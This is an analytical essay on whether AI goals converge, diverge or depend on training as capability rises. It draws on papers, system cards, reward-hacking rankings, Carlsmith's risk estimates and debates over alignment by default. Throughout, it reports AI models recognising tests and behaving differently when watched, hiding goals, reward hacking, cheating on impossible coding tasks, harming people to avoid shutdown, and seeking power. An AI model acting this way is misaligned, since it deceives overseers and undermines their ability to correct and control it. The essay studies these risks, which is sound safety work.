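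Schreiber and Goldstein found that alignment fell most in the models that started out best aligned. They suggest that emergent misalignment erodes a model's existing alignment, so better-aligned models have more to lose. The result could also be an artefact of the scale, since a model that starts near the top has more room to fall.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) compares six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, so the results don't reflect differences between companies. The researchers had each model repeatedly learn from its own output, using "Excellent" as a fixed cue. Misalignment, measured by how often a model complied with harmful requests, increased more in larger models and fell in the smallest. The researchers think larger models respond more strongly to context, which makes the training signal stronger. But the smaller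 models complied with more harmful requests to begin with, so they again had less room to get worse.

Larger models also seem to need fewer examples to learn good behaviour. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how many training examples it took to reduce a model's untruthfulness and risky dispositions to a target level. It estimates that a model ten times as large needs about an eleventh as many examples to correct untruthfulness, and about a third as many for risky dispositions. The larger model's advantage in correcting untruthfulness is much smaller when the target depends on the model's initial untruthfulness.

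The simplest explanation for both findings is that larger models learn more from whatever training they get. Suppose that every model starts with a 70% chance of being friendly. Good training raises this to 75% for small models and 90% for large ones, while bad training lowers it to 65% and 50%. If half of each group gets good training, 70% of the small models and 70% of the large ones will be friendly, so a model's size won't help predict whether it is friendly. But learning how a model was trained will remove about 0.15 bits of uncertainty for a large model and only 0.01 bits for a small one. In that case, the development path would matter more as models became more capable.

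### The record of successive models

Companies have published alignment tests for a series of increasingly capable models. In February 2026, Anthropic rated Opus 4.6 about as well aligned as its predecessor, Opus 4.5, although some kinds of misaligned behaviour had increased. Mythos Preview, which followed in April, was much more capable, and Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released. Anthropic reported a similar profile for Opus 4.8. In June, it rated the newer Mythos 5 slightly less well aligned than Mythos Preview and about the same as Opus 4.8.

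Models from the same company and about the same time make a better comparison. Anthropic judged Sonnet 5, also from June, less well aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models. On that evidence, capability and alignment went together. However, Sonnet 5 was also better aligned than the older Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic may have put more work into its leading models.

Later results don't follow a simple trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, reported no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reported that when the model worked as an agent, it helped with legitimate security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often of the models compared. A general increase in willingness to help could explain both of the Opus 5.5 findings.

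A developer can judge a new model to be both better aligned and riskier than its earlier models. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model and also probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The change therefore isn't evidence that each new model had worse goals than the last. In November the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that the risk from the next model was still low.

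OpenAI's results are similarly mixed. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled requests for help with fraud or violent attacks more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused fewer harmless requests. But OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor. A lower rate of observed misbehaviour is less reassuring if misbehaviour is harder to detect.

Developers' own reports mostly show alignment improving or staying about the same as capability rises, with some exceptions, but they don't show that capability is the cause. Each new model differs from the last in its training as well as its ability, and developers try to fix the problems they found in the previous one. A company that gets better at alignment while its models get smarter will produce a positive correlation even if intelligence has no effect on goals.

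The tests change too. Anthropic said in April that its monitoring and alignment assessment had improved since Opus 4.6. Better tests can make a new model look worse than an old one because they find more problems. Models that recognise tests can also make themselves look better. Comparisons of released models also leave out models that companies shelved, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. If companies tend to hold back models that do badly on safety tests, the released ones will look better aligned than the full set of models at the same level of ability.

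Outside tests can avoid some of these problems by giving every model the same tasks. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI systems, measured how often models reward hacked in 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives these figures:

| Model | Company | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
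| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. Anthropic's two models cheated at the same rate, although TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 on almost every capability that Anthropic tested. Rates differed far more between companies, as in the example of the two paths. This comparison is rough because the companies' models differ in ability as well as in training.

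The ranking also depends on what Gray Swan measured. Google's newer Gemini 4 models did best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded only 2.3% of the time. Resisting these attacks takes some skill as well as good intentions, so it measures a model's values less directly than reward hacking does.

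Anthropic relies on the development path when it estimates risk. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, partly because of the company's experience with earlier models and partly because of the specific processes it used to train the new ones. This is sensible if similar training keeps giving similar results. But one limitation the report lists is that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale. In Schreiber and Goldstein's coding experiment, someone who had tested only models below 200 billion parameters would have seen no consistent misalignment and could have wrongly concluded that the same training was safe for larger ones.

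## Why lower intelligence might predict goals better

In Schreiber and Goldstein's coding experiment, small models were easier to predict than large ones, because only some of the largest models became misaligned in both runs. Twelve models are too few to establish a general rule, but this is the pattern we would expect under divergence, where low intelligence predicts an agent's goals better than high intelligence does.

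Cooper names this reversed thesis in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* but sets it aside with the remark about benevolent ostriches. There are three reasons to take it more seriously. Simple agents have room for fewer goals, fixed drives control most of what they do, and their goals are easier to work out from their behaviour.

### Room for goals

If a thermostat's dial has 26 settings, from 5 to 30 degrees, the thermostat can have only 26 goals. An observer who hasn't seen the dial has at most log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, of uncertainty about which one it has. More generally, an agent that has n bits of memory for storing its goal can have at most 2ⁿ different goals, so

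H(G) ≤ n

for any group of such agents. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible goals. A person can want a room to be at 20 degrees, but can also want to cure malaria or to write a famous novel.

Bostrom allowed for this limit by including "more or less" in his thesis. But it is only an upper limit, so a million superintelligences copied from one original could all have the same goal, even though each could have had countless others.

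Intelligence can also remove goals. As a child, Cooper wanted to be both a palaeontologist and an astronaut, then realised that the two careers required skills too different for anyone to do both. Cooper expects high intelligence to reveal more such conflicts. This would make goals converge unless intelligence also led agents to develop as many new goals as it ruled out. Nobody knows which effect is larger. However, only very simple agents are guaranteed to have one of a few goals.

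### Fixed drives

An amoeba moves towards food and away from harmful chemicals, and can't do much else, so if you know what one amoeba pursues, you know roughly what they all pursue. People also inherit drives, such as hunger and fear, but they learn, copy one another and change their minds, so two people with similar drives can spend their lives on very different projects.

A commenter on Cooper's post argues that very intelligent people don't always seek resources. The commenter contrasts Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, with the physicist Edward Witten, who devotes himself to his research and does little to acquire outside resources. The pair also illustrates how much the goals of very intelligent people can differ.

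This argument works best within one kind of agent. A thermostat, an amoeba and a spam filter are all simple but do unrelated things, so someone who knew only that an object was simple would have little idea what it did.

Fixed drives may also make an agent's behaviour predictable without giving it much of a goal. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 LessWrong post, mentions that a misplaced chemical trail can lead an ant to walk in circles. Anyone watching could predict the ant's next step, but the ant presumably doesn't want to walk in circles. Another commenter imagines an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The oak won't pull the lever, even when the tree is dry. Describing an oak as "trying" to get water helps predict its behaviour only where oaks normally grow.

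### Variety and visibility

A dog that wants a sausage will usually try to take it. A thief who wants a painting might first spend a year working as a museum guard, behaving much like a colleague who loves art. Because of instrumental convergence, capable agents with very different final goals could all start by acquiring the same resources.

A capable agent may also recognise when it is being tested. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside researchers reported that capable language models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that some behaved differently when they identified a situation as a test. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It doesn't prove that a model has a hidden goal, because the model may simply have learned that certain kinds of question call for cautious answers.

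Hidden goals are a different problem from varied goals. Suppose half of weak agents and half of strong agents are friendly, and friendly agents always pass a certain safety test. Unfriendly weak agents never recognise the test, and 10% of them pass by luck. Unfriendly strong agents recognise it 80% of the time and then behave well enough to pass. When they don't recognise it, they also have a 10% chance of passing.

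| | Weak agents | Strong agents |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly before the test | 50% | 50% |
| Unfriendly agents that pass | 10% | 82% |
| Friendly among those that pass | 91% | 55% |
| Average uncertainty after the test | 0.24 bits | 0.90 bits |

Goals are distributed the same way in both groups, so intelligence and goals have no mutual information. But the test removes about three-quarters of an observer's uncertainty about a weak agent's goals, and only a tenth of the uncertainty about a strong agent's. Low intelligence makes goals easier to discover in this example, even though it doesn't make any goal more likely.

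A careless observer could even find a false correlation between intelligence and friendliness. The test would fail 45% of the weak agents but only 9% of the strong ones, so the strong agents would look much friendlier than they were.

### A survey of coherence

A capable agent's behaviour could also be hard to interpret because the agent has no consistent goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposes, in his "hot mess theory", that more intelligent agents usually behave less coherently. If he is right, it will often be a mistake to ask which single goal a highly intelligent agent is pursuing.

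To test the idea, he recruited 14 acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning, but didn't tell them his hypothesis. Some of them drew up lists of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entries in all. Five people ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, which he described partly as how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as optimising a single fixed utility function.

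Entries ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, among living creatures, among institutions and among machine-learning models. Machine-learning models also ranked much lower for coherence than living creatures judged equally intelligent. However, the participants disagreed widely about coherence, while they mostly agreed about intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein presents the survey as a pilot experiment with suggestive results.

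Some of the disagreement probably arose because the question also covered how far each entity avoided "self-undermining behavior", which isn't the same as having one simple goal. Someone with a family, a job and three hobbies may pursue all of them effectively, but no short description of a single goal would cover everything they do. A thermostat does much less, so its behavior is easier to describe that way.

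Sohl-Dickstein himself suggests that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and seem less so only because people understand fewer of their actions. In that case, the survey would be evidence that intelligent agents' goals are hard to observe, not that they are inconsistent.

The choice of institutions could also have created a correlation. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that both intelligence and coherence can help an institution become well known. Institutions with neither would rarely be listed. Among those listed, the less intelligent ones would tend to be more coherent, even if the two qualities were unrelated among institutions in general.

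Sohl-Dickstein concludes that people should worry less about a superintelligence that pursues the wrong goal. Another commenter replied with a parody in which amoebas reason that humans are too disorganised to threaten them. However inconsistent human goals may be, people kill huge numbers of amoebas by cleaning their kitchens. Sohl-Dickstein anticipates part of this reply, suggesting that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it uses coherently. An agent with 1,000 units of ability that uses 30% of them coherently would then have an effective ability of 300, compared with 9 for an agent with 10 units that uses 90% coherently.

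### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Sohl-Dickstein later joined a project that measured the behaviour of AI systems directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question many times and checked whether they kept making the same mistake. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

If someone throws a lot of darts at a target, bias is the distance from the bullseye to the centre of the cluster, and variance measures how widely the darts scatter around that centre. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

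error-incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction. The measure depends on the mixture of errors, not on how many there are. Here are two invented models:

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 60% |

Model B is more incoherent by this measure, although its answers vary less than model A's and its total error is a quarter as large.

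The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included science and general-knowledge exams, real software problems, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond if someone disconnected it. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

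Their most reliable finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions usually take longer, which might explain this, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

The relation with model size was less clear. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 was an exception on the general-knowledge exam. In the experiment with small networks, bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger, so error-incoherence rose.

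In Qwen3, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. This only weakly supports the idea that intelligence itself makes behaviour less coherent.

The trend on easy questions could partly come from mistakes in the exams. If an answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer will be marked wrong every time, which counts as bias. Hägele and colleagues assume for simplicity that there are no such mistakes.

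The coding measure also has a surprising property. Suppose a model passes a particular software test in a share p of its attempts. The error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Unless the model always passes,

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

For a single test, error-incoherence is therefore the same number as the pass rate, so a model that passes 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 90%. Over many tests, it is an average of the pass rates that gives more weight to tests the model often fails. A model could become more "incoherent" just by getting better at programming. This doesn't explain the finding about longer attempts, because tasks that take more actions generally have lower pass rates.

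### Whether scattered mistakes reveal goals

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique by RobertM on LessWrong, objects that the paper's measure would class a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias as highly incoherent, even though such a model could be extremely good at achieving its goals. The measure would also class a broken model as perfectly coherent if it always gave the same answer. One of the paper's researchers replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured, and that some of their writing had overstated what the results implied for alignment.

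RobertM also distinguishes a lack of ability from a wrong goal. A beginner at chess may lose in a different way every game while always wanting to win. The small networks that failed to reach the lowest point also lacked ability. They had learned to imitate a program that was heading there, but they couldn't follow its path accurately.

A commenter gave a good defence of the research, arguing that a capable system that had settled on the wrong goal should pursue it every time, as the system in the coin game kept running to the right. Scattered failures would therefore be some evidence that the system hadn't settled on a wrong goal.

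Whether a task can reveal a wrong goal depends on whether that goal would affect how the system does the task. In the coin game it did, because the system could either collect the coin or run past it. But a model with a hidden goal of making paperclips would have no reason to choose a wrong answer in a chemistry exam. Its mistakes would come from gaps in its chemistry knowledge, just as a friendly model's would, so the exam can't help us tell them apart.

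Some inconsistent behaviour comes from losing track of information. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* describes coding agents that follow the user's instructions at first but neglect them after thousands of words of other work. The author suggests repeating the important information just before the model decides. If the model then behaves well, its values probably weren't the problem. The author predicts that this would fix most inconsistent failures in long tasks, but gives no experimental results.

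Longer arguments may also lead to more varied answers no matter who makes them. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a short argument may make only a few answers to a question look plausible, while a long one could support many more. The difference in how varied the answers are between long and short attempts could then come from the questions rather than from how the models think.

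An agent can have a good reason to be unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random can't be outguessed. Such a player's choices might vary from round to round even though the goal stays the same.

The same model can also be more or less coherent depending on how people use it. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from o4-mini divided the variance by roughly the number of answers, without changing the bias. Averaging four answers from model B would reduce its variance from 0.06 to 0.015, and its error-incoherence from 60% to about 27%, without changing the model itself. Averaging is less practical when a model acts in the world, because the model often can't undo its first attempt.

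The safety questions are more relevant to goals than the exams. When the researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 one question about being disconnected, it switched between two answers almost every time. It may have had no settled preference about disconnection. But they chose this example because it was among the most variable, and the answer a model chooses is weak evidence of what it would do. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more consistent preferences, which is compatible with these results because a model can reliably prefer curing a disease to spreading it and still make scattered mistakes in biology.

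The researchers acknowledge in their summary that their method needs a clear target, such as a correct answer, so they can't use it to learn much about open-ended or hidden goals. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, adds that a model's answers could stay consistent while gradually drifting from reality, which a measure of consistency wouldn't detect. Her point is sound, though she has an interest in the problem because she founded a company that is developing a way to detect such drift.

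Even if scattered mistakes did show that a model had no stable goal, they would describe variation within one model, while divergence is variation between agents. Capable agents could each have a fixed goal but want different things, or they could all pursue the same goal erratically. The hot mess research therefore provides little direct support for the reversed thesis.

### Learning from weak systems

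Cooper is right that benevolent ostriches shouldn't reassure us. But researchers often have to study similarly weak systems, because the systems they worry about most don't exist yet. The reversed thesis matters whenever someone uses a weak, well-understood system to predict the goals of a stronger one.

In the earlier example with four goals, 70% of weak agents have goal A but only 25% of strong agents do. A researcher who had studied 100 weak agents would probably expect most strong agents to have goal A too. Studying a million more weak agents would give a more precise estimate of the 70%, but it wouldn't show that the figure for strong agents is 25%.

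If the difficulty is that strong agents have more varied goals, the researcher could solve it by examining strong agents directly. This would help less if the strong agents hid their goals, because a test that worked well on weak agents might give misleading results on strong ones. A researcher who had checked the test only on weak agents wouldn't know the results were misleading.

Variety in final goals needn't be dangerous, since strong agents might have many different goals that are all harmless. The reversed thesis also matters less when the stronger system is only slightly more capable than one researchers have already studied, and its developers trained it in the same way.

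The newest models in the hot mess experiments date from 2025, and AI companies have since trained models to complete much longer tasks, which requires fewer mistakes of every kind. If one mistake ruins a 100-step task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of its tasks, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish 90%. Sohl-Dickstein suggests watching for intelligence and coherence starting to increase together, because he thinks this would make the determined pursuit of a wrong goal more likely. A strong, coherent system could seem cooperative until its goal conflicted with ours, and experience with weak, erratic systems would not prepare us well for that.

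## What each answer implies for alignment difficulty and estimates of risk

Suppose a company has tested its current model, found nothing alarming and now plans to train a far more capable one. The relation between intelligence and goals affects how far the company can rely on those tests, what work it would have to do to make the new model safe, and whether it would gain anything by waiting.

### Five cases

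| If this is true | Developers would have to | Do tests on weaker systems carry over? | Does delay help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and goals are independent | Give every system good goals deliberately | Yes, as a rate of misalignment | Only if people use it to learn how to set goals |
| Capable systems tend to be benign | Check that "benign" includes being good for people | Yes, but strong systems will be better than the tests suggest | Not much |
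| Capable systems tend to be hostile or indifferent | Find a design that breaks the pattern, or limit what systems can do | No, because weak systems look safer than strong ones | A lot, if there is such a design to find |
| Goals depend on the development path | Choose training methods carefully and retest after every change | Yes, while the method stays the same | Yes, if people use it to compare methods |
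| Goals diverge as intelligence rises | Test every strong system directly | Poorly | Yes, if capability then rises in small steps |

If intelligence and final goals are independent, an AI's goals will get neither better nor worse as it gets smarter, so strong systems should be misaligned as often as weak ones. But a misaligned system could do more damage if it were more capable.

The benign case could still require alignment work, depending on how benign the systems are. A commenter on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* mentions Stuart Russell's frequent point that even if an AI's goals roughly match ours, they probably won't cover everything we care about, and an optimiser tends to push whatever it ignores to an extreme. For example, a machine that ran a city to maximise health, safety and wealth might abolish privacy if that made people slightly safer.

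In the hostile or indifferent case, the machine could have almost any goal that taking power from people would help it achieve, and it needn't hate anyone. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, studies agents with randomly chosen goals and finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most of them. But we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they offer unless we know something about its goals, so the idea may have little predictive value. It is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. A weak system with bad goals might therefore show no interest in power, while a stronger one with the same goals might try to seize it.

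*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't establish the claim that the argument for existential risk depends on. That is a good reason to give the hostile case a lower probability, but it isn't evidence that capable systems will be benign.

If goals depend on the development path, one company's good record is no guide to what others will build. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart.

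### Whether delay would help

Even where delay could help in theory, people might waste it. *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes the economics blogger Nicholas Decker's objection to AI 2040, a plan in which developers would pause at a high level of capability, use AI to research alignment, and only then continue. Decker compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers have no grand theory of why planes crash and instead fix one small problem after another. He doesn't think researchers will find anything deep without contact with the systems themselves.

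This is a good objection to pausing before anyone has built the relevant systems, but it is weaker against the plan as Decker describes it, because researchers would have highly capable AI to study throughout the pause. They can also build "model organisms", models they deliberately misalign to test ways of detecting and correcting the problem. Evan Hubinger recommends this in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, partly because it gives researchers more time with problems that ordinary models don't have yet.

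The computer scientist Boaz Barak has more practical doubts about a pause. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he says society's lack of preparation is perhaps the best argument for one, but he considers a pause unfeasible and isn't confident that governments would use the time wisely.

### Why a high correlation can be good or bad news

Suppose there are equal numbers of weak and strong systems, and half of the weak ones are friendly. If 90% of the strong systems are friendly, learning whether a system is weak or strong removes about 0.15 bits of uncertainty about whether it is friendly. If only 10% of the strong systems are friendly, it removes the same amount. The correlation is equally strong in both cases, but the chance that a strong system is unfriendly is 10% in the first case and 90% in the second.

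Evidence that intelligence and final goals are not independent doesn't necessarily justify a lower estimate of risk. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* dismisses the paperclip scenario, arguing that intelligence always comes with values, but an AI that valued its own growth could be at least as dangerous as one that valued paperclips.

### What the thesis contributes to the argument for risk

Tarsney sets out where the orthogonality thesis belongs in the usual argument. The argument needs three main premises:

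- Agents with most goals have a default tendency to seek power.
- Before deploying an AI, developers would find it hard to be very confident that they had removed this tendency.
- A superhuman AI that sought power could cause a catastrophe.

The thesis supports only the second premise, and doesn't establish it alone. If the thesis is true, developers can't rely on an AI's intelligence to guarantee any particular goals. Tarsney adds a separate claim, called alignment difficulty, that it is hard to give an AI the right goals or to be sure of having done so. He thinks it is unclear whether this claim is true.

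*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the orthogonality thesis only as a reason not to expect intelligence itself to ensure alignment. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) It then adds other reasons for concern, such as instrumental convergence, goals that change as a system learns, and competition between companies that leaves little time for research.

Cooper goes further and says the thesis has almost no practical relevance, so people who treat it as evidence of hostile AI may be giving AI safety too much priority over other causes. One reader replied that the thesis is still a useful answer to people who expect a superintelligence to be nice. The reader's own worry, however, depended on other things, such as many AIs failing to cooperate.

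Even if the thesis itself has little bearing on the risk, the strength and direction of any actual correlation between intelligence and final goals could greatly change estimates of that risk.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the argument into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters (people with excellent prediction records) to estimate the same probabilities. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports their answers from May 2023.

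| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms experts at important tasks | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
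| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | About 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith multiplied his six figures to get about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

A correlation between intelligence and goals would mainly affect the third step of Carlsmith's estimate. If capable systems tended to be benign, it might be reasonable to reduce that step's probability from 40% to 10%, which would cut his total from 5.1% to 1.3%. If they tended to be hostile, raising it to 80% would double the total to 10.3%. The probability at the fourth step would probably change in the same direction.

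Carlsmith himself discusses convergence at the sixth step. Losing power to AI would be less of a catastrophe if all sufficiently intelligent systems came to want something good. He notes that intelligence and final goals could be strongly correlated in practice even if Bostrom's thesis is true, a point he first heard from the philosopher David Chalmers. But he doesn't expect the rightness of a goal to make systems converge on it. He finds other possible reasons for convergence, such as intelligent agents having an incentive to cooperate, harder to assess.

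The hope that capable systems tend to be kind should count for less at the sixth step than at the third, because the sixth step assumes that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and taken power from everyone. That would be strong evidence against the hope. Someone who greatly lowers their risk estimate at both steps because of this hope might be counting it twice.

The superforecasters thought alignment would be harder than Carlsmith did, yet their overall estimate of the risk was much lower because they expected people to prevent or contain the damage. If they had put the probability that alignment is difficult at 10%, the product of their six figures would have fallen from about 0.2% to 0.04%. This product is lower than their overall estimate of 1% because each figure in the table is a median of many forecasts. So people who agree about how intelligence affects goals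 can still disagree about the risk.

Uncertainty about the correlation can also make an estimate like this too low. Suppose there is an even chance that capable systems tend to be hostile, in which case the third, fourth and fifth steps each have a probability of 80%. Otherwise they tend to be benign, and each has a probability of 10%. The average for each step is 45%, and multiplying 45% by itself three times gives 9%. But the true chance that all three happen is

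½ × 0.8³ + ½ × 0.1³ ≈ 26%

The simple product is too low because learning that alignment was hard would make the hostile case, and therefore the later steps, more likely. Forecasters are supposed to allow for this by assuming that the earlier steps are true, but Carlsmith warns that it is hard to imagine this adequately. He also warns that people may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the total. His figure is a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps.

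### Alignment by default

Some researchers now think the third step is probably false. Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued this in *Alignment will happen by default* (November 2025). He observes that as developers train models harder, the models get smarter and also better at doing what their developers want, whereas the classic fear was that training an AI ever harder on an imperfect measure would make it value strange things.

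In one experiment that Garriga-Alonso cites, a model working as a share trader used inside information when its managers put it under pressure. Instructions that strongly discouraged this behaviour reduced its frequency to nearly 0%, and instructions that strongly encouraged it raised the frequency to nearly 100%. He infers that the model was guessing what its managers wanted rather than acting on bad values. He also cites Cundy and Gleave (2025), who reduced a model's rate of lying from 25% to 5% by rewarding it for passing a lie detector that read its internal activity. He thinks developers can use each aligned model to help supervise the next.

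Several readers said that models lied to them constantly. One asked ChatGPT for quotations from a long document, and it invented some that were exactly what he hoped to find. Others called this hallucination, a failure of ability that should become rarer as models improve. Another reader pointed out that Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even when told to say that a task was impossible.

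A more serious objection is that present models may be too weak to show the problem. A chess program doesn't aim for good endgames until it can tell which endgames are good. Similarly, an AI might not seek power until it plans well enough to see why power would help. Garriga-Alonso replied that models have already read about this argument and write out much of their reasoning, so they should at least consider seeking power if they care about goals that power would serve. His critic thought models know a great deal but are still poor at working out new things for themselves.

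This exchange took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That incident supports the critic, because more capable systems did reason in roughly this way. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time, so the incident is not evidence that they wanted power for some goal of their own.

Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned, but he doesn't think developers have faced the hard part of the problem yet. People can still read what a model has done and judge whether it was acceptable. They won't be able to do this reliably once models do things too complicated for people to understand.

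In early 2024 he put probabilities on three ways that training could lead to catastrophic misalignment:

- **Pre-training alone** produces a misaligned model: 5–10%, which he has since lowered to 1–5%.
- **Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character** that the model learned from its training text: 10–15%.
- **Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world**, such as running a company, produces an agent with its own long-term goals: 20–25%.

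The last remains Hubinger's greatest concern, because such tasks reward acquiring resources and influence. If the resulting agent were a schemer, training that rewarded only its results would not constrain its real goal. Hubinger says the goal could drift arbitrarily far from what developers wanted. If so, highly capable systems might vary more in their goals than weak ones.

His argument about characters is more unusual. A weak model can imitate AIs from fiction, but it is bad at imitating a superintelligence. As the model improves, training may favour characters based on the model's own guess about how a real superintelligence would behave. Developers' experience with the earlier characters would be a poor guide to whether this new one is good or bad, and either could be the case. Results from tests on weaker systems might then not carry over, even if the training method stayed the same.

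Leike is more optimistic. In early 2025 he was getting nervous about the effects of reinforcement learning, but by January 2026 he thought that simple measures had worked well. For example, Anthropic tests whether a model will harm people to avoid being shut down. After the company added suitable training data, this behaviour fell to almost nothing, starting with Sonnet 4.5. But he says alignment is still on "easy mode", because people can understand what models do. His plan is for developers to build an AI that is about as good at alignment research as people are, check its work and let it solve the problem of aligning a superintelligence, rather than trying to do so directly themselves.

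Barak agrees that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but he doubts that current alignment is good enough and says it isn't improving fast enough to match the higher stakes. A model that makes half as many serious mistakes isn't safer overall if people trust it with decisions that are ten times as important.

Estimates of the overall risk have changed too. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher David Dalrymple reduced his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, has written that the risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and a large investment in safety. The two figures are similar but rest on very different assumptions about future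 safety work. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how much effort people put into reducing it.

People in this debate also use "by default" in different ways. In the replies to Cooper, one person used it to describe an AI picked at random from all possible AIs, and another to describe an AI built without a concerted effort to prevent disaster. Garriga-Alonso uses it to mean roughly that developers' current methods will probably be enough. AI could easily be misaligned by default in the first sense and aligned by default in the last.

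Garriga-Alonso's claim is therefore mainly about the development path. He thinks models learn what is good from human writing and that further training easily pushes them towards it. Even if he is right, that is no reason to expect an equally intelligent system trained differently to be friendly. The evidence supports him fairly well on the models of 2025, but much less on systems whose work people can't check. A later essay published by OpenAI calls for "extreme caution" because its author expects AI systems to increasingly drive their own development.

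### Updating on good test results

Suppose we aren't sure which relation between intelligence and goals is correct, and then learn that each newer model did better than the last on alignment tests. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of each hypothesis h after seeing evidence E:

P(h | E) = P(E | h) P(h) / Σ P(E | k) P(k)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses k. The figures below are purely illustrative. "Risk" is the chance that a superintelligence would be misaligned if the hypothesis were true.

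| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Risk | Chance of these test results | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 30% | 50% | 20% | 15% |
| Benign | 20% | 10% | 70% | 34% |
| Hostile | 10% | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Path-dependent | 40% | 30% | 50% | 49% |

To find the overall risk, we multiply each hypothesis's probability by its risk and add the products. This gives 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.09 + 0.12, or 38%, before the tests and about 28% afterwards. The test results are moderately reassuring, because they favour the benign and path-dependent hypotheses and make the hostile one very unlikely.

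Suppose that hostile systems would recognise the tests and behave well, so that their chance of producing these results is 70% instead of 10%. The overall risk then falls only to about 36%, and the probability of the hostile hypothesis rises from 10% to 15%.

More of the same evidence wouldn't help much either. If we treat each further round of good results as separate evidence, the original figures would bring the risk down to 22% after two rounds. But if hostile systems can pass the tests, the risk never falls below about 35%, however many rounds there are, because benign and hostile systems are then equally likely to do well.

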